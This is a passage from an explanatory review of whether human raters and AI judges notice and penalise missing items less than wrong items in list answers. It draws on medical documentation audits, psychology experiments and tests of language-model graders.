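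Suppose 100 raters have to choose between A and B, and 60 pick A. The forced choices would be the same if 60 raters firmly preferred A and 40 firmly preferred B, or if 20 firmly preferred A and the other 80 found either acceptable and split evenly. In the first case, the raters disagree about how to weigh the errors. In the second, most have no strong view, and a small change in the instructions could change 80 votes.

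Guerdan and colleagues prove that collecting more ratings doesn't help. Even if raters make no mistakes, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only when the task tells raters what to pick if several options seem reasonable. For example, a yes-or-no question could include a "maybe" option with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are defensible, and a choice between A and B could include a tie option with a similar instruction.

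The loss can lead developers to choose a worse AI judge to stand in for human raters. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges that looked best against forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen using response sets. One reason is that people and models may choose differently when two ratings both seem reasonable. In list grading, a person might then favour the shorter list and a model the longer one, though this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

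### How far instructions can move a count

Instructions can change the number of errors a reviewer reports even when the reviewer and the material stay the same. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One note in three*, a census of 565 notes on 142 consultations from three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. AI models first searched the notes for possible errors. A panel of AI reviewers, told to reject every candidate they defensibly could, then reviewed 5,898 candidates and kept 618.

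Fox and colleagues then reran the same model on 1,295 of the candidates, with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction. The model upheld 9.3 per cent of these candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. Results also varied between reviewers given the same strict instruction. One model found failures in 27.8 per cent of the sampled notes, and a model from another company found them in 54.8 per cent.

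The strict panel seems to have often rejected real errors because its instruction set a strict standard, so it wasn't simply more accurate. A physician on the research team, who didn't know the panel's verdicts, agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the panel had upheld, but also judged all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be genuine failures. The researchers had drawn those nine from candidates that the panel itself had rated important, so they don't represent all the rejections.

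These reviewers were AI models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. Still, the census gives a reason to be careful with published error counts from human reviewers. Omissions made up 23.1 per cent of all errors in the census, compared with between 54 and 86 per cent in earlier audits of AI-written notes. One earlier study instead counted the share of notes with an omission and found 18 per cent, close to the census figure of 15.4 per cent. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce gaps as large as those between the audits, though the audits also covered different products.

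An instruction can also make raters more lenient toward one kind of error. The panel rejected some candidate omissions because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, a reason that can't apply to invented facts. A human rater with a similar exception in their guidelines would report fewer omissions because of that exception alone, so someone running a planted-error test with only one set of guidelines could mistake the effect of the wording for rater bias.

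## Do human raters notice extra items more readily than missing ones?

Nobody seems to have tested whether human raters notice extra items in list answers more readily than missing ones. In the nearest comparison, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. Other research gives good reasons to expect people to overlook what is absent, but most of it tested tasks other than reviewing. Such a bias among people who grade lists is therefore plausible but unproven.

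Some studies of chatbot raters come close to addressing this question. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowd workers checked pairs of chatbot responses for errors, including whether any items in a list were repeated. A repeated item is a kind of extra item that raters can spot by reading carefully, even if they don't know the subject, but careful reading alone won't reveal a missing one.

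### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in some of the drafts. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the flawed drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians missed two thirds of them on average.

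In their review of this study, Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. They conclude that people miss omissions "but not selectively", though they call the comparison only indicative because they had tested AI judges on a different task.

The sample was too small to support much more than that. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that was two thirds of the sample, there were about 20 physicians, and between five and seven of them caught each error. A true difference of 20 percentage points between the two kinds of error could plausibly produce counts this close. The result is hard to reconcile with the very large gaps that some AI reviewers show, but it does not rule out a moderate bias.

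Biro and colleagues also measured whether physicians corrected an error, which isn't quite the same as noticing it. Physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the flawed drafts without any edits and failed to fix the error in about two thirds of cases, so they must have edited roughly three drafts in ten without fixing the error. Some may have noticed an omission but decided that the patient didn't need the information, and a study of corrections can't separate that decision from a failure to notice.

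The physicians don't seem to have realised how much they were missing. Three quarters of them considered the drafts safe, and 80 per cent agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

### Clinicians with the source in front of them

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks likely omissions and unsupported claims in AI-written medical summaries. They tested it with three clinicians, who completed 75 reviews. In 38 of the reviews, the clinicians had the source document but not the tool. Their task was to highlight important content missing from the summary and to edit the summary. Without the tool, they highlighted 50.4 per cent of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

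They found a larger share than Biro's physicians did, but they could compare the summary with its source and were told to look for missing content. A rater who has to give a list one overall grade may have neither advantage.

The 50.4 per cent also partly measures disagreement about what counts as an omission. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which source sentences were important and missing, with a human-written summary as a guide. In the hospital records, it classed 48.6 per cent of source sentences this way, or about 56 of the 115 in an average document. A clinician who marked only half of these may have read the others and thought them unimportant.

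Two clinicians who independently labelled a sample of the documents didn't fully agree on the omissions. Their agreement with each other, measured by F1, was 0.85 on the hospital records and 0.72 on consultation transcripts. Their agreement with GPT-5 was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. Even a very attentive reviewer would therefore have scored below 100 per cent. Lists of films or planets leave less room for such disagreement, because it is usually clear whether an item belongs.

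With the tool, the clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3 per cent of the omissions. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and three clinicians are too few to represent reviewers in general. The figures cover only omissions, so we can't tell from them whether the same clinicians would have caught a larger share of unsupported claims than of omissions.

Radiologists seem to do somewhat better on a simpler kind of omission, missing words that a reader can detect from the report itself. *Error detection in emergency radiology reports using a large language model* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 radiologists found errors in reports. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, they caught 61.8 per cent of the omissions on average, with individual rates from 42 to 92 per cent. A sentence that ends "fracture of the left" is obviously incomplete, but a list that should have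 ten films reads just as smoothly with eight.

The spread among the radiologists also matters. If one rater can catch more than twice as many omissions as another, the average from a study with three or four raters depends heavily on who they are. A fair comparison needs the same people to look for both kinds of error.

Human results on wrong statements often come from separate studies with different measures. Fox and colleagues cite results from MEDEC, a benchmark of clinical texts in which every error is a substitution of wrong content. Two physicians judged whether each text contained an error, and their accuracy was 81 and 69 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 50.4 per cent for omissions, because accuracy includes correct verdicts on error-free texts. If half the texts were error-free, a physician who never reported an error would still be 50 per cent accurate.

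In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot in a breast surgery clinic, raters judged the accuracy and completeness of AI summaries of 62 patient charts separately. They gave 84 per cent of the summaries a high score for accuracy, but scored 45 per cent negatively for omitting pertinent information. People evidently can notice omissions when asked about them. However, nobody had planted errors in these summaries, so the difference may only mean that the AI left out more than it got wrong.

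### Judging by what is there

*For the record*, a narrative review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

*Omission neglect* is the tendency to judge something from the information given without allowing for what is missing. David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues studied it in experiments from the early 1990s onwards. Participants typically read a short description of a single product and rated it. Those who knew little about that type of product often formed strong opinions from a few favourable details, even when the description left out important ones. Those who knew more were more likely to notice the gaps and give a moderate rating.

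A rater who sees only answer A (eight of the ten correct items and nothing else) is in a similar position. The rater finds all eight items correct and sees no sign of the other two, so may grade the list as though it were complete. The analogy is loose, though, because a missing product detail could be good or bad, while a missing list item is always an error. The product raters also weren't looking for gaps, as a grader with a completeness scale should be.

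The *feature-positive effect* is a difficulty in learning from absence. Jenkins and Sainsbury found it in pigeons around 1970. The birds learned quickly when a distinctive mark on a display signalled food, but had great trouble when the mark's absence signalled food. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found a similar effect in adults. Participants saw sets of symbols, learned which symbol in each set was "good", and had to work out why. They found the rule much more easily when the good symbol had a distinguishing feature than when it lacked one.

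Raters can learn from written instructions that missing items matter, but those who learn the job from graded examples have to discover this themselves, so the effect could still influence them. They might learn the rule "lists with wrong items get low grades" sooner than "lists with gaps get low grades" because they can see the wrong items. This is speculation, but a company could test it by training two groups of raters on the same examples and telling only one group which items are missing.

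An experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) is closer to the task of reviewing a list. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a final category for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that each category would cause. Those who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 per cent to the final category. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Their estimate for the final category should have risen to about 47 per cent to account for the missing causes, but it rose only to about 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

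That result is more troubling for list grading than the other two, because the diagram included an explicit reminder that it might be incomplete. People responded to the missing causes, but far too little. However, the experiment had no false causes, so it can't show that people notice extra items more readily. The researchers also didn't ask people to name the missing causes, though doing so might have led them to think harder about the gaps.

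### Lawyers who thought their search was nearly complete

Blair and Maron (1985) tested whether people can tell how much of a set they have found. They studied a database of about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75 per cent of the documents relevant to each request. Trained searchers ran queries, and the lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they believed they had reached that target.

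To estimate what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge their relevance. The lawyers didn't know whether a document came from a search or a sample. On average, about 79 per cent of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches had found only about 20 per cent of all the relevant ones.

For example, lawyers who had found 200 relevant documents and believed this was 75 per cent of the total would expect about 67 more in the database. If they had found only 20 per cent, there would be 800 more. The lawyers knew the case well and had judged individual documents carefully, but they misjudged how many relevant documents they hadn't seen.

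The wording of the documents helps explain the mistake. One dispute concerned an accident, but people on one side tended to write about an "event" or an "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" returned only documents that used the word, with no sign that others existed. The lawyers could discard an irrelevant document as soon as they read it, but they never saw the relevant documents with unexpected wording.

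This is strong evidence that experts can badly misjudge completeness, but weaker evidence about grading AI answers, because the lawyers were judging their own search, done with the software of the time. Someone who has just worked on a search may be more inclined to believe it succeeded than a rater who receives a finished list, but the rater may know even less about what the search missed.

### Why nobody can confirm completeness from the list alone

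Chen and colleagues argue that reviewing the items on a list cannot establish that nothing is missing. A reviewer can rule out over-inclusions by checking that every listed item belongs, which takes eight checks for a list of eight films. To rule out omissions, the reviewer has to establish that no other film belongs, and the list doesn't show when to stop looking.

A rater who judges every individual item correctly can still miss an omission. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a film won a particular prize, once someone names the film. She confirms all eight films on the list, then thinks of fifty others and correctly rejects them. There may be no other winner, or there may be a ninth that she hasn't thought of. Her 58 judgements are correct either way, so she can't tell from them whether the list is complete.

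She needs some further information that limits the possibilities. A reference set would do, and so would a document that contains every possible answer. The number of correct items is enough too, if it is reliable. When a prize has had exactly ten winners and the list names ten different films that all won it, nothing can be missing. In symbols, if L is the list and S is the full set:

if L ⊆ S and |L| = |S|, then L = S

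A reviewer who knows how many items a list should contain can confirm that it is complete by checking only the listed items for errors and repetitions. If the list is too short, the reviewer can tell how many items are missing but not which ones.

Without such information, a favourable review may provide little reassurance. Suppose half of all lists have a gap, and a reviewer finds the gap in 30 per cent of those lists, which is about how often Biro's physicians caught an omission. The reviewer never reports a gap that isn't there. If the reviewer approves a list, the chance that it still has a gap is:

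(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

The review has lowered the chance of a gap from 50 to 41 per cent. If the reviewer caught half of the gaps, as the clinicians in *CARE* did with omissions, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. The same formula applies to wrong items, but a patient reviewer with good evidence for every listed item might catch 95 per cent of those. An approved list would then have about a 5 per cent chance of containing a wrong item.

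Chen and colleagues also point out that reviewing only by deletion tends to leave a list incomplete. Answer B has all ten correct items and two wrong ones. If each reviewer deletes 90 per cent of the wrong items but also 5 per cent of the right ones by mistake, then after three independent rounds B will have almost no wrong items but, on average, only 8.6 right ones. B is then much like A, though each reviewer can truthfully say that nearly everything on the list is correct.

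The argument is limited, however, because a rater who can't prove that a list is complete may still notice a missing item. Anyone who knows the Beatles will notice if a list of the band's members lacks Ringo Starr, and that one missing name proves the list incomplete. The argument explains why raters should be less sure that a list has no gaps than that it has no wrong items, but it can't be used to predict how often they will catch either error, which depends on the rater, the question and the time available.

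### What could reconcile the findings

The results for physicians may be consistent with the psychology research. Biro's physicians reviewed the drafts without a source document, so they had to rely on medical knowledge both to recognize false statements and to notice what a good reply would have included. It would therefore be unsurprising if they caught both types of error at similar rates. This explanation is a guess, because the study didn't vary what the physicians had in front of them.

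A source document makes both false statements and omissions easier to find, but it may help more with false statements. In the hospital records that Bedi and colleagues used, the average source had 115 sentences and its summary had about 17. A reviewer can look for unsupported claims by checking the 17 sentences against the source. To look for omissions, the reviewer must decide whether each of the 115 sentences is important and whether the summary covers it. This takes more work the longer the source is relative to the answer, although a search function or a well-organised source could reduce it.

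The same difference arises when a rater checks a list answer using a web browser. Someone who knows nothing about South African film can search for each title in a list of prize-winners and find out whether it won. To discover a missing winner, the rater has to find a full list of winners. If one exists, a single search may turn it up, and the rater could then notice extra and missing titles equally well. If none exists, the rater can still check the titles in the answer but has no easy way to find missing ones.

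Expertise narrows this difference because experts can think of missing items themselves. The noticing bias may therefore be largest among raters who don't know the subject but can look things up. The mechanics and the lawyers show that expertise doesn't fully remove the bias. Expertise also helps people spot false items, so it would remove the bias only if it raised the detection rate for omissions by more than the rate for false items.

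A rater who knows how many items a list should have can notice that some are missing without knowing anything else about the subject. Anyone who remembers that there are eight planets can tell that a list of seven is wrong. But a rater who expects too many items will report omissions in a complete list. For example, a rater who assumed that the Silwerskerm film award had one winner a year would expect six films from 2017 to 2022, and would report two missing from the full set of four.

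Wrong items also differ in how hard they are to check. A rater can spot a repeated item without any research, but may need several minutes to rule out a film that was nominated for a prize and didn't win. A plausible but false drug interaction could take an expert much longer. A rater who accepts such items without checking will miss over-inclusions too. On some questions, people may catch more omissions than over-inclusions, for instance when a list lacks a famous item and includes an obscure false one.

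Time may matter as much as any of these. Clinicians in *CARE* spent 11.4 minutes on each review, and *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* earned £0.30 for giving overall scores to a pair of responses, a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than 83 seconds on each pair. Someone comparing A and B in that time would have about four seconds for each of their 20 listed items, even if they didn't look for missing ones. A rater working that fast might show little noticing bias because they would miss most errors of both kinds.

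## Which error do people penalise more once they see both?

In the few everyday settings that researchers have tested, people who know about both kinds of error usually mind misses more than false alarms. This preference weakens or reverses when a false alarm leads to something expensive. None of these studies had people grade list answers, though, and the available ratings of AI answers don't show how raters weigh the two errors against each other.

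### Alarms, forecasts and meeting requests

In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) asked people how much inaccuracy they would accept from imaginary systems for the home and office. One was a burglar alarm that recognises members of the household and texts the owner when a stranger comes in alone. For each system, participants read 16 descriptions that combined four levels of precision with four levels of recall, all between 0.5 and 1. The descriptions gave counts, such as how many of ten real events the system had caught and how many times it had reported one that never happened. Participants didn't have to notice the errors themselves, so their answers reflect only how they weighed them.

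From 50 people's answers, Kay and colleagues estimated a weight, α, for each system. At 0 people care only about recall, at 1 only about precision, and at 0.5 about both equally. The formula that best matched the answers was a weighted geometric mean:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

Their analysis gave a probability of 81 per cent to this formula and 17 per cent to the F-score. The table applies the estimated weights to answer A (eight of the ten correct items and no wrong ones) and answer B (all ten correct items plus two wrong ones).

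| System | α | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that texts the owner | 0.36 | 0.867 | 0.936 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 | 0.892 | 0.915 |
| Locator for colleagues | 0.49 | 0.892 | 0.915 |
| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 | 0.900 | 0.908 |

B wins in every row, but only narrowly in the last. A would win if α were above 0.55.

The two alarms use the same technology and differ only in what they do after a detection. One group of 24 people judged both, and their α was 0.42 when the alarm sent a text and 0.53 when it called the police. The difference has a 95 per cent interval of 0.01 to 0.22, so it could be very small. Its direction is what one would expect, though, since a mistaken police call wastes much more than the few seconds lost to a mistaken text.

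Kay and colleagues also surveyed 22 users of weather forecasts for Seattle. Of these, 88 per cent said it was worse for a forecast to miss rain than to predict rain that never fell. But the estimated α was 0.46, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.55, so their ratings favoured recall only slightly, if at all. Most people can agree on which error is worse while thinking it only a little worse. Preference labels from these people would make that small difference look large.

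The same people rated forecasts they had actually used more leniently than imaginary forecasts of equal accuracy, and their ratings of the real forecasts varied less with accuracy. People may therefore state harsher penalties in a survey than they apply in practice.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, had people use a faulty system instead of imagining one. Their email assistant highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the user's calendar. Each participant handled 20 emails, and the assistant got ten of them wrong. One version made eight false highlights and missed two requests, and in the other these numbers were swapped. Both versions had an accuracy of 50 per cent and an F1 of 0.5.

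The 325 people who passed the attention checks preferred the version that missed fewer requests but produced more false highlights. They rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher than that of the version with few false highlights, and its acceptability at 5.65 out of 7, against 5.12. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the opposite preference, which they describe as the general belief among practitioners. They suggest that people preferred fewer misses because missed requests take more work to fix. A user can ignore a false highlight, but has to enter the date and time by hand when the assistant misses a request.

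Both versions of the assistant correctly highlighted five meeting requests, so the emails must have contained seven genuine requests when it missed two and thirteen when it missed eight. People with the second version had nearly twice as many meetings to schedule, and they may have been rating the extra work as well as the mistakes. Participants also discovered the missed requests simply by reading their email, whereas someone reading a list of films has no similar way to discover what is missing.

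The evidence on people searching for information is older and less direct. In *The relevance of recall and precision in user evaluation*, Su (1994) observed 40 people from an academic setting while professional searchers looked for material on their behalf. Su compared 20 measures with each person's own judgement of the search's success. Measured precision had no significant correlation with success, but satisfaction with the completeness of the results and satisfaction with their precision both did. This suggests that users had their own idea of what precise results were.

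Su concluded that users seemed to care more about finding everything than about precision, but the study did not test recall. Satisfaction with completeness reflects only what users believe about recall, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were satisfied after finding a fifth of the relevant documents. Su could also have missed a moderate link between precision and success, because with 40 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant.

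### Who pays for the mistake

Su thought that how much users cared about recall depended mainly on what they wanted the information for. A student who needs three good articles for an essay loses nothing if the search misses thirty others, but a patent lawyer who overlooks one earlier invention may lose the case. The Noisy Channel (2009), a blog about search, cites legal, patent and national security work as tasks where people spend hours or days establishing whether a piece of information exists. It argues for benchmarks that treat recall as at least as important as precision.

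A similar argument for penalising omissions more applies in medicine, even if both kinds of error do the same harm when uncorrected. Suppose a clinician reviews a list of drug interactions before using it. The clinician may look up a false interaction and dismiss it, but nothing on the page prompts a check for a missing one. If the clinician fails to catch 10 per cent of the false interactions and 70 per cent of the omissions, a grader who wants to minimise harm should penalise an omission seven times as heavily as a false interaction.

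Raters can therefore be justified in penalising the two errors unequally if users notice one more often than the other. But the ratio of the penalties depends on how often users catch each error, and the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors about equally often. Equal catch rates justify equal penalties, unless the omission is more harmful to begin with. The argument is also weaker if a computer acts on the list without anyone reviewing it. If pharmacy software blocks a prescription for every listed interaction, for example, a false item could deprive a patient of a drug they need.

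Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that medical documents must be free of both inaccuracies and omissions. Their method for evaluating AI-written medical text, *DOCLENS*, breaks the text and a human-written reference into separate claims, then measures recall and precision on those claims. They measure precision partly to save time for clinicians, who shouldn't have to read superfluous details. They don't say that either error is worse. Every claim in the reference counts equally, so leaving out a penicillin allergy lowers recall as much as leaving out a mild cough.

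Paid raters face none of these consequences, and they rarely know who will use the answer. The participants in the alarm survey at least imagined the system in their own homes. Without that context, a rater may fall back on a general feeling about which error is worse, and we can't infer that feeling from the studies of users.

### What ratings of AI answers show

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, collected 12,600 judgements of how complete and correct AI answers were. The questions were about news articles, and some called for lists, such as which groups a team of human rights activists was working for. Five of the study's eight crowd workers judged each answer. With the article in front of them, they labelled the answer complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all of it. They also listed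 the missing sentences and explained their choice in writing.

Overall, 67 per cent of the labels were "complete", 11 per cent "missing minor", 4 per cent "missing major" and 18 per cent "missing all". The workers often disagreed. On the yes-or-no question of whether an answer was complete, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.328, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Some of this disagreement was about how much a gap mattered. In one example, several workers pointed out that an answer had left out the possibility that Sherpas might not return, but they chose different labels for the gap. The usual way to turn such labels into numbers makes the difference look large. If "missing minor" is worth 70 points out of 100 and "missing major" 30, two workers who noticed the same gap end up 40 points apart. Wadhwa and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read each explanation and score it with a fixed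 rubric, which deducted 5 to 30 points for minor gaps and at least 40 for major ones. The average scores were 78.6 for "missing minor" and 50.9 for "missing major".

This is direct evidence that people who notice the same omission can penalise it differently. It doesn't show whether they penalise omissions more than false statements, because the workers judged correctness separately, by marking whether the answer was faithful to the article, and never had to decide which error was worse. A developer who wants a single grade would have to decide that when combining the two judgements. The labels could also bias the result. Completeness had four levels, so an answer with a small gap could still earn most of the credit, but there was no "minor falsehood" label for an answer with a small error.

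In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of crowd workers gave 900 responses a single overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group marked the same responses for ten types of error. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Making false statements and misrepresenting information in the user's request each lowered it much less.

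The ten error types did not include omission. Raters could mark down a response with too much in it for irrelevance, repetition or false statements, but they had no obvious category for a response with too little unless it refused to answer or broke a length requirement. The researchers drew some of their types from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, and cite his maxim of quantity as a reason to count repetition as an error. Under that maxim, speakers should also give as much information as the conversation requires, but none of the ten types corresponds to that part.

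The analysis therefore can't measure how much an omission lowers a score. If the workers did penalise omissions, the penalty would appear as unexplained variation or be attributed to another error that tends to occur alongside them. For example, an off-topic response usually also leaves out what the user asked for, so part of the apparent penalty for irrelevance may be a penalty for omission.

The small penalty for false statements is also hard to interpret, because the workers who gave the overall scores may not have noticed them. In a second experiment, the researchers checked some responses themselves and found that crowd workers had underestimated the rate of factual errors, particularly when the response sounded confident. Raters might also miss a wrong list item when the response sounds confident.

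Separate scores for accuracy and completeness may not measure the two errors independently either. As an attention check, the researchers included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These were obviously irrelevant but no less true, yet the workers marked them as less factual. Similarly, a rater who notices that a list is incomplete could start to doubt the items it does contain and lower its accuracy score too.

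### When a correct item lowers the grade

A list can also lose marks for including an item that belongs. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) argue in *The Presenter's Paradox* that people who evaluate an offer tend to average its parts, so a mildly good part makes the whole look worse when the other parts are excellent. People who put an offer together, however, expect evaluators to add the parts up, so they include everything good they have.

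In the first of seven experiments, Weaver and colleagues asked some participants how much they would pay for an iPod Touch with a cover, and asked others about the same package with one free music download. The average was $242.19 without the song and $176.71 with it. Another 12 participants were asked which package would seem more valuable to customers, and 11 chose the one with the song.

Only about 40 people named a price, and their prices varied widely, so the true difference could be anywhere from about $4 to $127. But Weaver and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings, including hotel advertisements. They also tested the explanation by leading evaluators to consider the parts of an offer one at a time, and the evaluations then came closer to the sum of the parts' values.

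On a list, the equivalent of the free song is a correct but minor item. Suppose two answers list countries that grow coffee. One lists Brazil, Vietnam and Colombia, and the other adds Malawi and Nepal, which grow small amounts. A rater might give each famous producer 9 out of 10 and each small one 4. Adding the small producers raises the total from 27 to 35 but lowers the average from 9 to 7. A rater who averages will prefer the shorter list, although the longer one has more correct items and no wrong ones.

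To a developer who looked only at the label, this rater would seem to dislike over-inclusion, but checking the items would show that the rater had penalised correct ones. This is only a prediction, because the experiments were about products and other offers, not factual answers. It also seems more likely for coffee producers than for planets, since all eight planets belong in the answer equally and a rater has little reason to value Neptune less than the others.

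Suppose a rater gives each right item 1 and each wrong item 0, then either averages or adds the scores. The average is the list's precision. The total is the number of right items, which is recall multiplied by the size of the reference set. Averaging gives A 1.00 and B 0.83, while adding gives A 8 and B 10. So two raters who notice every error and agree about every item can still disagree about which list is better if one averages and the other adds.

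### What a second list changes

Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found in four studies that people average the values of something's parts when they judge it alone, but add them when they judge it next to an alternative. In one study, law professors judged candidates for an academic job. Adding publications in middle-ranking journals to a publication in a top journal lowered a candidate's rating when the professors saw that CV alone, but raised it when they saw two CVs side by side.

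An older experiment is closer to answers A and B because some of the extra parts are plainly defective. Hsee (1998) asked people to value sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had those 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set valued the smaller one more highly, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. Hsee argues that people who judge something alone rely on what is easy to evaluate. A broken plate is obviously bad, but it is hard to say whether 24 pieces is a lot without seeing another set.

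The preference for less in separate judgements has replicated reasonably well. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"* (2023) reports a mostly successful replication of Hsee's work. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk, describes a replication with 403 participants. The effect appeared in all three repeated studies, though in one it was less than half its original size. The preference for more in side-by-side judgements had weaker support, although it seems the more obvious result.

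If list answers work the same way, raters may favour A when they grade A and B on separate days, but B when they compare them. Raters would then be harsher on wrong items when grading a single list, and harsher on omissions when giving a preference label. Nobody appears to have tested this with list answers. The prediction assumes that raters recognise the wrong items, which is much harder than recognising a broken plate.

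Comparison also shows the rater possible omissions, an effect that doesn't depend on how people combine items. B contains four items that A lacks, and a rater who looks them up will find that two belong and two don't. This counteracts omission neglect, but only for items that appear in one of the lists.

Comparing two lists doesn't reveal an item missing from both, and this can reverse the verdict. For example, eight countries border Austria: Germany, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Italy, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. List 1 names Germany, Italy and Switzerland. List 2 names those three plus Hungary, Poland and Croatia.

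A careful rater compares the lists and looks up the three countries that appear only in List 2. Hungary borders Austria, so List 1 has an omission. Poland and Croatia don't, so List 2 has two over-inclusions. The rater also confirms the three shared countries, and has now checked every country on the screen and found four correct ones. If the rater treats these four as the full set, List 1 has a higher F1.

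| | Correct countries | Wrong countries | F1 if the full set has four | F1 with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.545 |
| List 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.571 |

When the reference set includes all eight countries, List 2 is better. The four countries that neither list names lower both scores, but they lower List 1's score more. The rater judged every country on the screen correctly and applied F1 correctly, but still chose the wrong list.

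Not every rule has this problem. If a rater subtracts wrong answers from right ones, List 1 gets 3 points and List 2 gets 2, regardless of how many countries are missing from both. A rater using this rule would choose the same list after seeing the full set. But without the full set, the rater would still be misled about how good the lists are, since List 1, the better one under this rule, names only three of Austria's eight neighbours.

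A rater may also miss a wrong item that appears in both lists, because they may concentrate on the differences. If both lists had named Poland, a hurried rater might have taken the agreement as a sign that it was correct. The rater could still have caught the error by checking each listed country, but this would not have revealed that Slovenia was missing.

Comparing two answers reveals fewer omissions when both leave out the same items. If each answer omits three of ten correct items, and the omissions are independent, on average only 0.9 items will be missing from both, so the comparison will expose about two of each answer's three omissions. But developers often compare answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt, and a model that lacks information about three obscure items will probably omit them each time. The rater then sees two lists of the same seven items, and nothing in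 either suggests that the other is incomplete.

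## Do language models used as graders share the asymmetry?

In most published tests, language models catch extra or altered content far more often than missing content. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients showed no such gap. But the models' asymmetry depends on the grading method and can reverse when the model checks an answer against a list of required facts, one at a time.

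Whether model graders share the asymmetry matters because they increasingly supply the labels that people once did. Human raters may have different biases that partly cancel out, but when a developer uses one model to label an entire dataset, that model's bias affects every label. Models also write many of the answer keys that other graders use.

### Reviewing answer keys

Chen and colleagues ran their planted-error test on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using 240 answer keys. Each key lists the words that can express a given meaning, according to WordNet. The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

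| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Right words removed per clean key | Words added per clean key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words about six or seven times as often as they found missing ones. They readily added words, about one to each complete key, but when a key was incomplete, they rarely named the missing words.

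The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also added between five and six words to each complete key. From a complete key of five words, it typically removed one. Some of the added words may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the model may have made fewer mistakes than it appears.

Luck also inflates the figures for wrong words, so the ratio of seven to one overstates the difference in skill. The keys had only three to eight words, and the 7B model removed about two right words from each error-free key. Deleting words that freely will catch some planted errors by chance. With five right words and two planted ones, deleting two at random would catch each planted word 29 per cent of the time. The model's 71 per cent is well above that, but chance gives almost no help in finding a missing word, because the reviewer would have to guess it from the whole of English.

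Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, on the same kind of synonym key and on lists that follow from a mechanical rule. The last column shows the result after subtracting the false-alarm rate, with its 95 per cent interval, in percentage points.

| Lists | Planted error | Caught | Clean lists with the same kind of edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule (114) | Over-inclusion | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30.3 (21.5 to 39.5) |
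| Mechanical rule (114) | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | 9.2 (−1.3 to 19.7) |
| Synonyms (240) | Over-inclusion | 85.8% | 65.4% | 20.4 (13.3 to 27.3) |
| Synonyms (240) | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 (−33.7 to −20.8) |

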